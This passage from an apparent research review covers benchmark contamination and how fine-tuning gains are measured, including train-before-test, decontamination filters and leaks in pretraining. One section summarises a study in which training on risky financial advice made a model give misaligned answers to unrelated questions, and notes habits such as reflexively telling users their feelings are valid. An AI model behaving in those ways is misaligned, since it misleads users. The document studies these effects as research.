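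### Train-before-test

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) turned this adjustment into a general method. They fine-tuned 61 base and instruct models with up to 14 billion parameters separately for each of 24 benchmarks, using the benchmark's own training set, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models.

They mainly wanted to know whether benchmarks agree on which models are best. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The average over all pairs of benchmarks rose from 0.52 without the extra training to 0.76 with it. Ignoring ties, this means that two benchmarks agreed on which of two models was better 88% of the time, up from 76%.

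Zhang and colleagues weren't studying instruct-minus-base differences either, but their example ranking for question answering shows what happens to them:

| Model | Rank of base, tested directly | Rank of instruct, tested directly | Rank of base after equal training | Rank of instruct after equal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 1 | 17 | 1 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2 | 24 | 3 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6 | 9 | 6 | 7 |

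Here the instruct models started behind their base models, which would normally count as an alignment tax. After equal training, each instruct model ranked directly below its base. So differences in preparation can produce an apparent tax as well as an apparent bonus. These ranks are approximate, because the researchers lined up the rankings of two benchmarks as closely as the error margins allowed.

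An instruct model and its base have the same pretraining, so it's not surprising that they score similarly once both have trained for the same test. Task-specific training may also overwrite some of what the instruct model learned in post-training. Zhang and colleagues say their method compares models' potential, meaning what the models can achieve after adaptation. They still recommend direct testing to measure how well a model works without that adaptation.

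### Practice with one known answer

Equal training would be more informative if it taught the base model as little as possible. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) introduces a method that comes closer to this. Wang and Heckel also worried that the choice of training set affects the result. When they fine-tuned one small maths model on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets, its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, varied by over 16% depending on the dataset.

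Their method has two stages of reinforcement learning. In the first, the model practices on a single problem with a known answer, which mainly teaches it the expected format. In the second, it practices on the benchmark's own questions without the answers. It writes 32 responses to each question, and training rewards those that give the most common answer.

Practicing on the test questions could be a form of contamination, even without the answers. To check for this, Wang and Heckel trained models on half of the MATH500 questions and tested them on both halves. The models scored nearly the same on each half.

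Unlike the other two studies, this one compared fine-tuned models directly with their bases. The table shows accuracy for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and for Oat-Zero, a version of it fine-tuned for reasoning.

| Model | MATH500, as reported | MATH500, after equal practice | OlympiadBench, as reported | OlympiadBench, after equal practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.6 | 40.5 | 0.1 | 9.6 |
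| Oat-Zero | 50.0 | 46.3 | 14.7 | 12.5 |
| Difference | 49.4 | 5.8 | 14.6 | 2.9 |

Equal practice removed 88% of the difference on MATH500 and 80% on OlympiadBench. Fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, including the official instruct model, had an average reported lead of 27 points over the base model, and equal practice removed almost all of it.

One exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which learned from solutions written by a much stronger model and kept its lead over the base after both models had equal practice. Wang and Heckel take this as a sign that learning from a stronger model can improve reasoning itself.

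These results are better evidence of elicitation than the earlier ones because the base model had only one correct answer to learn from. It can't have learned much new mathematics from one answer, so it must already have had most of the ability.

But the "as reported" scores come mostly from the original papers, which may have used different prompts and settings. The base model's score of 0.6% also suggests that it was failing to produce a readable answer, which a better prompt might have partly fixed. Wang and Heckel also limited answers to 3,072 tokens, which could lower the scores of models that reason at length, so the true advantage of DeepSeek-R1-Distill may be larger than they measured.

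Most of the fine-tuned models in this study were also specialized for maths. A general instruct model trains on many kinds of data, and practice could have a different effect for each kind.

### Removing data sources from Tülu 3

Tülu 3 can be used to examine the effect of practice skill by skill. The team chose its data based on scores on one set of benchmarks and kept a second set unseen until the end.

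| Skill | Benchmarks used in development | Unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU, PopQA, TruthfulQA | MMLU-Pro, GPQA |
| Reasoning | BigBenchHard, DROP | AGIEval English |
| Maths | MATH, GSM8K | DeepMind Mathematics |
| Coding | HumanEval, HumanEval+ | BigCodeBench |
| Instruction following | IFEval, AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval-OOD, HREF |
| Safety | Average of six tests | None |

Lambert and colleagues kept the second set of benchmarks to see how far their choices had overfitted to the first, the development benchmarks. The recipe includes practice for the development benchmarks, and its three sets of RLVR problems are named after GSM8K, MATH and IFEval.

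The team also ran ablations, removing one source of data from the SFT mixture and retraining the 8-billion-parameter model. If the source taught a general skill, removing it should lower both the development score and the unseen score. If it only provided practice for the development benchmark, the unseen score should stay about the same.

One ablation removed all the "persona" data, which consists of synthetic prompts that a language model wrote from the point of view of many invented people. These prompts include the instructions written around IFEval's 25 types of constraint, as well as some maths and coding problems. Without this data, the IFEval score fell from 72.8 to 53.6. On IFEval-OOD, which tests the same skill with new constraints, the score barely changed (17.6 with the data and 18.0 without it).

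The persona data therefore raised the model's score by 19.2 points on IFEval and by practically nothing on its unseen counterpart. The model had apparently learned to satisfy 25 kinds of constraint rather than to follow precise instructions in general. Removing IFEval's test items from the training data would have preserved nearly all of this gain.

It's also possible that IFEval-OOD is too hard for a model of this size. If the new constraints require abilities that an 8-billion-parameter model lacks, better instruction following might not show up in the score. Testing a larger model, or using easier new constraints, would help settle this.

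Removing the maths data had a very different effect. The MATH score fell from 31.5 to 23.5, and the DeepMind Mathematics score fell from 32.3 to 23.3. The loss was slightly larger on DeepMind Mathematics (9.0 points), which the team hadn't looked at, than on MATH (8.0), which it had used. Leaks are an unlikely explanation, because the team had dropped every dataset it found to be contaminated with an unseen benchmark.

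So the model learned something from the maths data that is useful beyond MATH, though it's less clear that what it learned was mathematics. A model that has learned to write out its working and mark its final answer clearly will do better on almost any maths test. Part of both drops may also come from training on less data, since maths prompts make up more than a third of the SFT mixture.

### Practice may be what users want

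People who defend training on the test task can accept all of these results and still see nothing wrong with it. Doing hundreds of practice problems before an exam isn't cheating, and it is often how students learn the subject. In the same way, a developer who wants a model to be good at maths should train it on maths.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues are sympathetic to practice on the task. They compare it to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which better prepared runners for the thin air. The organizers didn't ban altitude training afterwards, and athletes came to see it as an excellent way to train. The researchers likewise propose giving every model the same preparation instead of trying to forbid it.

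Even learning a format can be valuable. Wang and Heckel applied their method to a benchmark in which the model diagnoses patients from their history, examination and test results. The accuracy of MedGemma-3-4B, a small medical model, rose from 69.4% to 86%. The model probably didn't learn any medicine, but a hospital would prefer the more accurate version. Similarly, someone who asks for exactly three paragraphs is better off with a model that has practiced this, whether or not it can handle unusual constraints.

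Gains from practice are real improvements at the task, but they don't show that post-training made the instruct model more capable in general. The 19 points that persona data added are useful mainly to people who need the 25 kinds of constraint that IFEval tests.

### Telling a learned format from a learned skill

The most direct test is to ask the same questions without lettered answers. A model that has learned more facts should keep its advantage, but one that has learned only how to answer lettered questions should lose it, as the newer models lost their lead on MMLU.

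A tester can also keep the format and change the content. A model that has learned a general skill should do better on new problems that require it, as Tülu 3 did on DeepMind Mathematics. This second test is necessary because, as the IFEval result shows, a model can learn more than a test's answer format and still learn only a narrow skill. It can learn to write exactly three paragraphs, for example, without getting better at other constraints.

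The amount of training the base model needs to catch up also matters. If training on one problem with a known answer is enough, the model probably already had the ability. If it needs hundreds of thousands of worked solutions, the training may have taught it either the format or the subject, and we can't tell which from the fact that it caught up.

For an open mixture like Tülu 3's, an experimenter could separate the effect of learning the format from the effect of learning mathematics by training another version of the base model. This version would get the same number of maths examples, with the same layout and style of solution, but only problems the base model can already solve. It would learn the format without much new mathematics. If it scored nearly as well on MATH as the model trained on the original problems, most of the gain would come from format. If its score stayed close to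 the base model's, the model trained on the original problems must have learned something from them beyond the format.

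## Whether filters find enough of the leaked material

If the filter misses leaked questions, the filtered model F has still trained on part of the test. Its score stays partly inflated, so the retraining comparison understates the effect of the leaks. If the filter also deletes good training examples by mistake, F may lose ability unrelated to the leaks, which would push the comparison toward overstating their effect.

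### One leaked question in four versions

The baker question from the Tülu 3 example makes a convenient test case: "A baker sells 12 loaves each morning and 9 each afternoon. How many loaves does she sell in 5 days?" The answer is 105. Suppose a fine-tuning mixture contains one of these versions:

- Verbatim: the same words and numbers.
- Numbers changed: "A baker sells 15 loaves each morning and 7 each afternoon. How many loaves does she sell in 6 days?" The answer is now 132.
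- Paraphrased: "Each day a bakery sells a dozen loaves before noon and nine more after lunch. What are its total sales over five days?"
- Translated: "Eine Bäckerin verkauft jeden Morgen 12 Brote und jeden Nachmittag 9. Wie viele Brote verkauft sie in 5 Tagen?"

The table shows what each kind of filter would probably do with them.

| Version | Full-string matching | N-gram matching (Tülu 3 rule) | Embedding matching | Language-model judge |
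|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | Catches it | Catches it | Catches it | Catches it |
| Numbers changed | Misses it | Misses it when all three numbers change | Usually catches it, along with many unrelated baker problems | Depends on the judge's instructions |
| Paraphrased | Misses it | Misses it | Usually catches it | Usually catches it |
| Translated | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it if the embedding model handles both languages | Usually catches it |

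### Matching strings

Full-string matching looks for a training text identical to the test question, usually after converting both to lowercase and removing punctuation. It produces almost no false alarms, but it misses a copy if a single word has changed. It also misses copies with an added line such as "Show your working", unless the filter strips such lines first.

N-gram matching tolerates small edits because it only looks for shared runs of words or tokens. Longer runs produce fewer accidental matches, so *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open-source models, used runs of 8 tokens for questions instead of the default 5. But a filter that requires long runs misses short questions, because a question with fewer than 13 words can never match a 13-word run.

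The amount of overlap required for a match matters just as much. Tülu 3 requires more than half of a question's tokens to match, while some audits flag any question that shares a single n-gram with the training data. *SRPO* (2026), which presents a training method for reasoning models, used the single-match rule with 8-grams and flagged 3 of the 500 questions in MATH-500. All three matches turned out to be stock mathematical phrases.

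N-gram matching cannot find a thorough rewording, whatever its settings. The K2-Horizon team acknowledges that its filter will not find paraphrased or translated benchmark items. The filter removed very little, and even in the SFT reasoning data, which had the highest rate, only 0.026% of documents matched. That rate covers only near-copies, so the number of reworded questions in the data remains unknown.

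### Matching meanings

Embedding matching flags pairs of texts whose embedding similarity exceeds a threshold the experimenter chooses. It can flag the paraphrased baker question, but there may be no good threshold. The version with changed numbers has nearly the same wording as the test question, so it probably scores as more similar than the paraphrase, although only the paraphrase has the same answer. A threshold low enough to flag the paraphrase could also flag every other problem about selling bread.

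This difficulty led Lambert and colleagues to choose n-gram matching for Tülu 3. The choice is reasonable for building a model because it keeps useful data, but it also leaves reworded questions in the mixture, which is a problem when measuring contamination.

Similarity of meaning may also be a poor guide to what a model learns from an example. In *OPTIMSYN*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared synthetic training data with their validation questions. They found that similarity in embedding space often failed to predict how much the training data helped, and that similarity in gradients, which describe how an example would change the model's parameters, was a better predictor. This is only indirect evidence about decontamination, because they compared whole datasets and weren't looking for leaked copies.

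### Asking a language model

A language-model judge compares a training example with a test question and decides whether the example leaks the question. It can recognize a translation and distinguish similar problems about a baker that need different calculations, but someone still has to define what counts as a leak.

A training problem that differs from a test problem only in its numbers is hard to classify, because its answer is no help on the test but its method is exactly the one the test requires. *LARK* (2026), a paper on choosing training examples for reasoning models, checked 31 near-matches between its training pool and MATH-500 by hand and cleared all of them because none of the training answers carried over to the test problems. Nvidia's judge for its Nemotron models, in contrast, has a separate category for leaked methods and treats it as contamination. The two teams could therefore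 report different amounts of leakage for the same pair of problems.

### The objection to string matching

A year before Tülu 3, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) made the best-known case against relying on n-grams, in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*. They reworded and translated test questions so that string matching missed them, then fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter model on the new versions. The model scored about as well as GPT-4 on the benchmarks, although GPT-4 was far more capable.

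One proposed method uses embeddings to find the training examples nearest to each test question, then asks a strong language model whether any of them is a rewording. The embedding search doesn't need a perfect similarity threshold because the language model can reject false matches.

The fine-tuning result shows that a training mixture can pass an n-gram filter and still inflate scores. But Yang and colleagues deliberately trained on reworded questions, so their score is closer to a worst case than to what an ordinary mixture would produce. Spiesberger trained on smaller amounts of reworded questions and also found inflated scores, though the effect varied a lot with the model and the length of training. How much a weak filter matters in practice therefore depends on how many reworded questions are in the data, and counting them requires a better filter.

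### Nvidia's two-stage filter

The pipeline described in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* applies the same idea to a very large mixture. The reported percentages imply about 23 million post-training samples and 30,000 benchmark questions, or roughly 700 billion possible pairs. A strong judge can't read that many, so the pipeline has to narrow them down:

1. It reduces each training sample to its problem statement and strips text that recurs throughout the dataset, such as standard instructions.
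2. It measures how many of a benchmark question's 8-word and 13-word runs appear in the sample. It also compares embeddings of short, overlapping chunks of the two texts, so that a leaked question can stand out inside a long prompt.
3. For each question, it shortlists the 20 samples with the highest combined score and the top two on each signal. A pair goes to the judge if its embedding similarity is at least 0.75 or at least half of the question's runs match.
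4. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, labels the pair and rates how severe the contamination is. The pipeline removes the sample if the rating is high enough.

Nvidia removed 20,671 samples this way, 14,793 from the SFT data and 5,878 from the reinforcement-learning data. These samples are the roughly 0.09% mentioned earlier, an average of about 11 for each of the 1,808 matched questions.

The judge found severe contamination in only about 3% of the pairs it checked, so most of the shortlisted texts were similar but not serious leaks. Deleting the whole shortlist would have removed a lot of legitimate training data.

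To test the pipeline, Nvidia made more than 10,000 altered versions of questions from GPQA Diamond and Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of tasks that a model carries out in a computer terminal. The 13 kinds of alteration included typos, cropping, paraphrase, translation and restatement in more abstract terms. The team mixed these with a similar number of harmless texts on the same subjects. The judge caught 87.5% of the altered Terminal-Bench questions and 79.1% of the GPQA ones, and wrongly flagged only one harmless text.

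If real leaks were equally hard to detect, and all the removed samples were real leaks, then about 3,000 to 5,500 leaked samples would still be in the data:

20,671 / 0.875 − 20,671 ≈ 3,000

20,671 / 0.791 − 20,671 ≈ 5,500

This is a rough guess. Many real leaks are plain copies, which are easier to find than a deliberately disguised question. But the shortlist holds at most 24 samples per question. If that limit applies to a whole dataset at once, the filter could miss some copies of any question that has more than 24, and Evol CodeAlpaca had more than 30 near-copies of each leaked HumanEval problem.

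Nvidia's account of the pipeline includes no comparison with a retrained model. Readers outside the company can therefore tell how many benchmark questions those 20,671 samples overlapped with, but not how much the samples would have raised the scores.

### When a fifth of a benchmark is under suspicion

An audit can also leave the amount of leakage almost undetermined. Chanda, Sureka and colleagues (2026) developed a method for choosing a fine-tuning mixture from 309 tasks in *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations*. Their pool combines the decontaminated Tülu 3 data with older instruction datasets, and they compared about 6.07 million of its examples with six benchmarks.

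Chanda and colleagues found no exact duplicates of benchmark questions in the pool. In five of the benchmarks, fewer than 1% of questions shared a run of 13 tokens with the pool. In MATH-hard, the most difficult problems in MATH, 275 of 1,324 questions (20.77%) did. They treat these as candidates that need further judgment, since mathematical expressions and standard instructions can also produce a match. They also searched for paraphrases and translations, but report results only for the exact and 13-token searches.

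The high rate is consistent with the presence of decontaminated Tülu 3 data, because this audit flags smaller overlaps than the Tülu 3 filter does. For example, a 60-token question that shares one run of 13 tokens with a training prompt has a 22% overlap. That is enough for the audit to flag it, but well below the 50% that the Tülu 3 filter requires.

The candidates make a big difference to what the scores could mean. The highest MATH-hard score in the main experiments was 32.7%, for a version of Qwen3.5-9B fine-tuned on 50,000 examples. If all 275 candidates were real leaks, and the model would otherwise have scored 32.7% on them, they could have added at most:

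0.2077 × (1 − 0.327) = 0.140, or 14 points

If none of these candidates were real leaks, the answer is zero. The hand checks in *SRPO* and *LARK* found every match they covered to be harmless, so many of these candidates are probably harmless too. But the two checks covered only 34 matches in total, and both used different training data from the data considered here.

The size of the training set is a simpler reason to doubt that the effect was anywhere near 14 points. The model trained on 50,000 examples, less than 1% of the pool in the audit, so it probably never saw most of the matching ones. Running the same search on only those 50,000 would give a much better estimate and leave fewer candidates to check by hand.

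### How missed leaks hide the effect

Suppose the filter misses some leaks and also deletes some useful examples. The leakage estimate from the random-removal control then becomes:

S(R) − S(F) = L − M + W

L is the true effect of all the leaked material, and M is the part of that effect that remains in F because the filter missed some leaks. W is the ability F loses because the filter deleted useful examples, beyond what R loses from random deletion. The surviving gain has the opposite error, since it is too high by M and too low by W.

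M can be large even when the filter finds most of the leaked examples. Suppose 200 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions have leaked, and the mixture contains four copies of each. A clean model gets 54% of the leaked questions right, while a model trained on all the copies gets 72%. Ignoring spillover to other questions, the true effect is 0.2 × (72 − 54) = 3.6 points.

If the filter finds 600 of the 800 copies, the measured effect depends on which copies it finds. If it finds every copy of 150 questions and no copies of the other 50, the experimenter measures 0.15 × 18 = 2.7 points. If it instead finds three copies of each of the 200 questions but misses the fourth, reworded copy, and that copy is enough to keep accuracy at 66%, the experimenter measures only 0.2 × (72 − 66) = 1.2 points. The filter removes three quarters of the copies in both cases, but in the second the experimenter detects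 only a third of the inflation.

In a 2026 Alignment Forum post, Rosser and Lee give a real example of this uneven relationship, though they weren't studying benchmark leaks. They mixed 6,000 harmless conversations with 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, and training on such advice makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions too. They then tried several methods of choosing 6,000 examples to remove, retraining the model each time.

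| Method of choosing what to remove | Share of risky examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random choice | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| Gradients (EK-FAC) | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Changes in the model's activations | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe trained on activations | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 97.3% | 0.0% |
| Known source labels | 100% | 0.0% |

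The gradient method removed 71% of the risky examples but eliminated only about a third of the misbehavior. The activation method removed slightly fewer but eliminated two thirds. It evidently matters which examples remain, so an experimenter can't correct the measured effect using the filter's detection rate alone, for example by dividing the effect by 0.71.

The judge did best here, which is encouraging for filters like Nvidia's. But telling risky financial advice from ordinary conversation is easier than deciding whether two algebra problems are the same.

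### How wrongly removed examples exaggerate it

A filter that deletes too much can make leaks look worse than they were. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which describes a family of open models, reports that its filter removed 60,367 of 346,751 examples (17.4%) from one multilingual source, but only 47 of 219,223 from another. The team attributes the high rate mostly to false positives, which it describes as common in multilingual data.

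If a model trained without those 60,367 examples scored lower on a multilingual benchmark, it would be wrong to attribute the whole drop to leaks. A control that removes random examples only partly corrects for this, because a filter selects the examples that most resemble the test.

Suppose the unfiltered model U scores 58, and the filter flags 5,000 maths examples. Only 500 are real leaks, and removing them lowers the score by 2 points. The other 4,500 are legitimate problems that closely resemble the test, and removing them lowers the score by another 2 points, so the filtered model F scores 54. The control model R is trained without 5,000 ordinary maths examples, which lowers its score by only 0.5 points, to 57.5.

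The estimated leakage is 57.5 − 54 = 3.5 points, but the true effect is 2 points. The extra 1.5 points come from losing better teaching material. The scores are the same as in the original invented example, where the true leakage was 3.5 points, so no one could detect the error from the scores alone.

A better control would delete examples that look suspicious but aren't leaks. A pipeline like Nvidia's produces many of these, since its judge clears most of the shortlist. An experimenter could keep the real leaks and delete an equal number of cleared examples with similar wording and subject matter. If the model trained on this data does as badly as F, the drop probably came from losing relevant training examples.

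It also helps to retrain with more than one filter, as Gunasekar and colleagues did for phi-1. A strict filter that removes only obvious copies tends to underestimate the effect of leaks, and a loose one that removes everything similar tends to overestimate it. If both give estimates of about 2 points, the experimenter has less reason to worry about either error. If one gives 1 point and the other 10, the experimenter hasn't learned much about leaks yet.

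### Why no change is hard to interpret

Sometimes filtering makes no difference. The flagged examples may have had no effect, or the filter may have missed the ones that did. It's also possible that the model learned something from the flagged examples but can learn the same thing from the rest of the mixture.

Most of Rosser and Lee's post is about a puzzle of this kind. They started from OLMo 3 7B after mid-training, a late phase of pretraining that concentrates on maths, code, instructions and reasoning. They fine-tuned it on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of OLMo's SFT data, using LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small number of added parameters. Then they looked for the examples responsible for seven behaviors, including using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue, telling users their feelings are valid and refusing harmful requests.

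For each behavior, researchers used judges, probes, activations or gradients to find the 10% or 25% of examples that seemed most responsible. They removed those examples, retrained the model and compared it with one trained after random removal. For most behaviors, none of these methods did better than random removal, with refusal the main exception.

Only about 0.2% of the examples combined the word "valid" with words such as "feeling" or "concern", yet removing 10% of the data didn't make the model less likely to tell users that their feelings were valid. Removing all the bold markers from the training data didn't reduce the share of answers with bold text either.

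Rosser and Lee suspect this is because the mid-trained model already had these habits as part of an assistant persona, and almost any chat data could bring them out. Training on coding problems alone brought out most of the same behaviors, including presenting both sides, even though coding problems presumably contain few examples of it. OLMo's mid-training data also included the Tülu 3 data. When Rosser and Lee started from a checkpoint before mid-training, filtering worked somewhat better, especially for validating feelings.

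Their small fine-tuned model gave a usable assistant answer only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published OLMo model, so a full training run could respond differently to filtering. They also measured behaviors, not benchmark scores. Their result applies better to general test-taking habits than to memorized answers, because coding data can bring out a general habit but can't teach a model the answer to a particular history question.

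The filtered examples may have taught the model something even if removing them doesn't change its score. For example, a model may learn from leaked GSM8K questions to mark its final answer clearly, but it can learn the same thing from thousands of other maths problems. Removing the leaked questions would then leave its score unchanged, even if they would have raised it as the only maths examples in the mixture.

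Rosser and Lee's work on refusal suggests a way to tell these cases apart. Training on coding problems alone didn't increase refusals. When they added back the examples that their judge and probe had linked to refusal, the refusals returned, which is good evidence that those examples cause them.

To run the same test for leaks, an experimenter could add the flagged examples to a small, clean mixture with little similar material, and add the same number of ordinary examples to another copy of it. If the flagged examples raise the benchmark score more, but removing them from the full mixture doesn't change the score, then other examples in the full mixture provide the same benefit. These could be ordinary practice questions or reworded test questions that the filter missed, and the experimenter would have to read the remaining examples closest to the test to find out which.

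## Whether the base model's score is a fair baseline

Filtering the fine-tuning mixture, even perfectly, does not change the base model. *Rufus-Air* screened its SFT mixture and every set of reinforcement-learning prompts for benchmark questions. But it started from an existing base model, GLM-4.5-Air-Base, so the screening did not remove the effect of any test questions in that model's pretraining data. The surviving gain is S(F) − S(B), so any error in S(B) becomes an error in the gain.

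A leak in pretraining can distort the gain in either direction. If the base model already answers leaked questions correctly, S(B) is too high and fine-tuning seems to achieve less than it did. But the base model may also have learned answers that it doesn't give when tested. If clean fine-tuning leads the model to give those answers, the score rises, and the rise looks like an ordinary benefit of fine-tuning.

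### The two-by-two design

An experimenter can measure both effects by pretraining the base model twice, once with the leaked questions and once without, and then fine-tuning each version on a clean mixture and on a leaked one. The scores below are invented, and the two leaked rows show two ways a pretraining leak could affect them.

| Pretraining | Base model | After clean fine-tuning | After leaked fine-tuning | Surviving gain |
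|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 40 | 54 | 57.5 | 14 |
| Leaked, visible in the base score | 46 | 57 | 58.5 | 11 |
| Leaked, dormant in the base model | 40.5 | 57 | 60.5 | 16.5 |

In both leaked rows, the pretraining leak adds 3 points to the score after clean fine-tuning. A visible leak also adds 6 points to the base score, which lowers the measured gain from 14 points to 11. A dormant leak adds only 0.5 points to the base score, which raises the measured gain to 16.5. Someone with a single base model would see only one of these gains and couldn't tell that the clean figure is 14.

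The design also measures an interaction, meaning how much the effect of a fine-tuning leak depends on whether pretraining leaked too. If S(leaked, clean) is the score after leaked pretraining and clean fine-tuning, then:

interaction = [S(leaked, leaked) − S(leaked, clean)] − [S(clean, leaked) − S(clean, clean)]

For the visible leak, the interaction is (58.5 − 57) − (57.5 − 54) = −2 points. The fine-tuning leak adds less because the model had already learned some of the answers. For the dormant leak, the interaction is zero, so the effects of the two leaks add up. A positive interaction would mean the leaks strengthen each other.

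When the base model has the visible leak, filtering the fine-tuning mixture lowers the score by only 1.5 points instead of 3.5. This negative interaction matters for the view that filtering lowers scores only slightly, because a small drop may mean that the base model had learned the answers before fine-tuning began.

Interactions are hard to measure. If scores have a standard deviation of s points between seeds and the experimenter trains k models for each of the four combinations, the standard error of the interaction is 2s/√k. When s is 1 point, getting a standard error of 1 point takes 16 fine-tuning runs. Pretraining everything twice takes far more compute, so researchers use very small models or continue pretraining an existing one.

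### Leaks that reappear after clean fine-tuning

Singh and colleagues (2024) measured contamination only in pretrained models and left post-trained ones to future work. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) studied post-trained models in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, running the half of the design in which the fine-tuning data is uncontaminated.

The researchers continued the pretraining of four small base models, two from the Qwen2.5 family and two from Gemma 3, with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters. Each model trained on 25 billion tokens of web text, code and maths. In the contaminated runs, the first 2 billion tokens also contained five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test sets. The researchers then post-trained the clean and contaminated models on the benchmarks' official training sets, using either supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which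 the model writes several answers to each question and training favors those that score above the group's average.

Scores on the leaked benchmarks rose sharply soon after the leak, then fell back. By the end of the 25 billion training tokens, the contaminated base models scored about the same as the clean ones. But after post-training, the contaminated models led by more than 2 points, and by as much as 4, in all but one comparison. An experimenter who had filtered only the fine-tuning data would have counted this lead as a gain that survived decontamination.

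After SFT, the contaminated models did better only on the leaked benchmarks, but after GRPO they also did better, by a smaller margin, on HumanEval and on GSMPlus, which consists of edited GSM8K questions. Kocyigit and Yildirim take this as a sign that reinforcement learning can turn a leak into more general ability. The GSMPlus result is weak evidence for that, since a model that remembers the original questions may also do better on edited versions.

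The leads are also small compared with the noise. Kocyigit and Yildirim calculated 95% intervals as if the two models had answered different questions. For GSM8K's 1,319 questions, such an interval is about ±3.5 to 3.8 points when accuracy is between 30% and 70%, so a lead of 2 to 4 points could easily be chance in any one comparison. The more convincing evidence is that nearly all the comparisons point the same way. A paired analysis and several seeds would have given a clearer result.

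### When fine-tuning makes a contaminated model worse

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pretrained models from scratch, which gave them full control over the contamination. The models had 34 million to 344 million parameters and trained on 20 tokens of web text per parameter. The researchers added 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set (5,000 problems, about 1.4 million tokens) to the training data.

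For the largest model, one copy made up about 0.02% of the training text and 100 copies about 2%. Accuracy hardly changed with up to 10 copies and jumped at around 100. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, accuracy fell to almost zero, so the models had memorized the text without learning to solve the problems.

Schaeffer and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the separate MATH training set and measured the loss on the test set, meaning how badly each model predicted the reference solutions. Fine-tuning lowered the loss when the pretraining data contained fewer than 10 copies of the test set, made no difference at 10 copies, and raised the loss above 10.

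This seems to happen because fine-tuning both teaches a contaminated model about maths solutions in general and overwrites some of what it had memorized. On problems with changed numbers, which no model could have memorized, fine-tuning lowered the loss in 14 of 17 conditions. On the real test set, forgetting outweighed this improvement once the leak was large enough. A heavily contaminated base model could therefore show an alignment tax even when fine-tuning taught it more about maths solutions.

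This is consistent with the dormant leaks that Kocyigit and Yildirim found, because they used five copies, which is in the range where fine-tuning lowered the loss. But Schaeffer and colleagues don't show that fine-tuning brings dormant answers back, because it also lowered the loss of models with no leak. They also used models that are tiny by current standards, with one training run per condition, and a change in loss doesn't necessarily change the number of correct answers.

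More training on fresh text weakened the leak's effect in both studies. Schaeffer and colleagues trained some models on up to 16 times as much data. The extra training lowered the test loss of models with little or no contamination but raised it for more contaminated ones, because the leaked problems became a smaller part of their training. The loss began to rise at 32 copies for the 34-million-parameter model and at 1 copy for the 93-million-parameter model. An old leak in a long pretraining run may therefore matter less than its size suggests, although the results of Kocyigit and Yildirim are a reason to check again after fine-tuning.

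### Leaks late in pretraining

If training on new text weakens the effect of leaked test questions, those seen near the end of pretraining should affect the score most. *Olmo 3* focused its decontamination on these late stages, which are the 100 billion tokens of mid-training and the long-context training that draws on the same data. Its tool samples short runs of words from each document and looks for them in the benchmarks. When it finds a match, it checks the surrounding text and removes the document if enough of that text matches too.

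The team found complete test or validation sets in the data, often with template text inserted between the parts of each question. Much of this came from existing collections such as Flan, which consists of older benchmarks rewritten as instructions.

The team ran mid-training with and without decontamination to measure the effect of the leaks. Scores on DROP, SQuAD and the maths test Minerva were substantially lower without the leaked material. Part of the difference may come from losing ordinary practice questions, because the decontamination tool removes benchmarks' training questions as well as their test questions. It removed more than 60,000 training examples for DROP alone.

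The tool found all of GSM8K in the training data, but the model trained without it scored higher on the benchmark. The developers of Marin, another open model, had seen the same effect and attributed it to leaked questions in a different format from the one used in the test. So a leak can lower S(B), which would make the gain from fine-tuning look too large.

Mid-training also makes the distinction between base and instruct models less clear. The Olmo 3 team deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in its mid-training data. In a test on an intermediate mixture, this data raised the average base score from 48.8 to 50.7 and the maths score from 43.1 to 48.7. Fine-tuning has less to add to such a base model, so two developers could report different gains just because one used this kind of data in mid-training and the other used it in fine-tuning.

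### Filters that favor benchmark questions

Developers usually select web pages with a classifier that predicts quality. In *GAPERON*, which presents a family of open French-English models, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) tested whether such classifiers also select benchmark questions. They mixed 35 questions from MMLU, GSM8K and GPQA, with their answers, into 99,965 ordinary web documents and ranked all the documents with four classifiers.

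The DataComp-LM classifier ranked every MMLU and GSM8K question in the top 5% of pages. A developer who keeps only those pages would therefore make leaked questions about 20 times as common in the training data. Godey and colleagues point out that this classifier was trained on synthetic instructions and popular explanations on Reddit, which resemble a question followed by a worked answer. Their own classifier, trained on broader judgments of quality, did not favor benchmark questions much.

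They also searched the training data of two earlier Olmo models for exact copies of MMLU questions. They found 1% of the questions in the first model's data and 24% in that of OLMo 2, whose developers had used the DataComp-LM classifier. These are rough estimates, because the search counts generic phrases such as "Which of the following statements is true?" as matches and misses leaked questions whose formatting differs from the original.

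The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored 6.2 points higher on the matched questions than on the others. But Gaperon's early 8-billion-parameter model, trained on a different selection of data, also scored 6.2 points higher on them. The matched questions may be easier, or the same web pages may be in both models' training data. Either way, we can't tell how much the leak raised OLMo 2's score.

Godey and colleagues also contaminated some models on purpose. They continued training a late checkpoint of their model "Pepper" on ordinary data mixed with benchmark test sets, and called the result "Garlic". Separately, they fine-tuned Pepper on the Tülu 3 SFT data. The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter models, all tested with five worked examples in the prompt.

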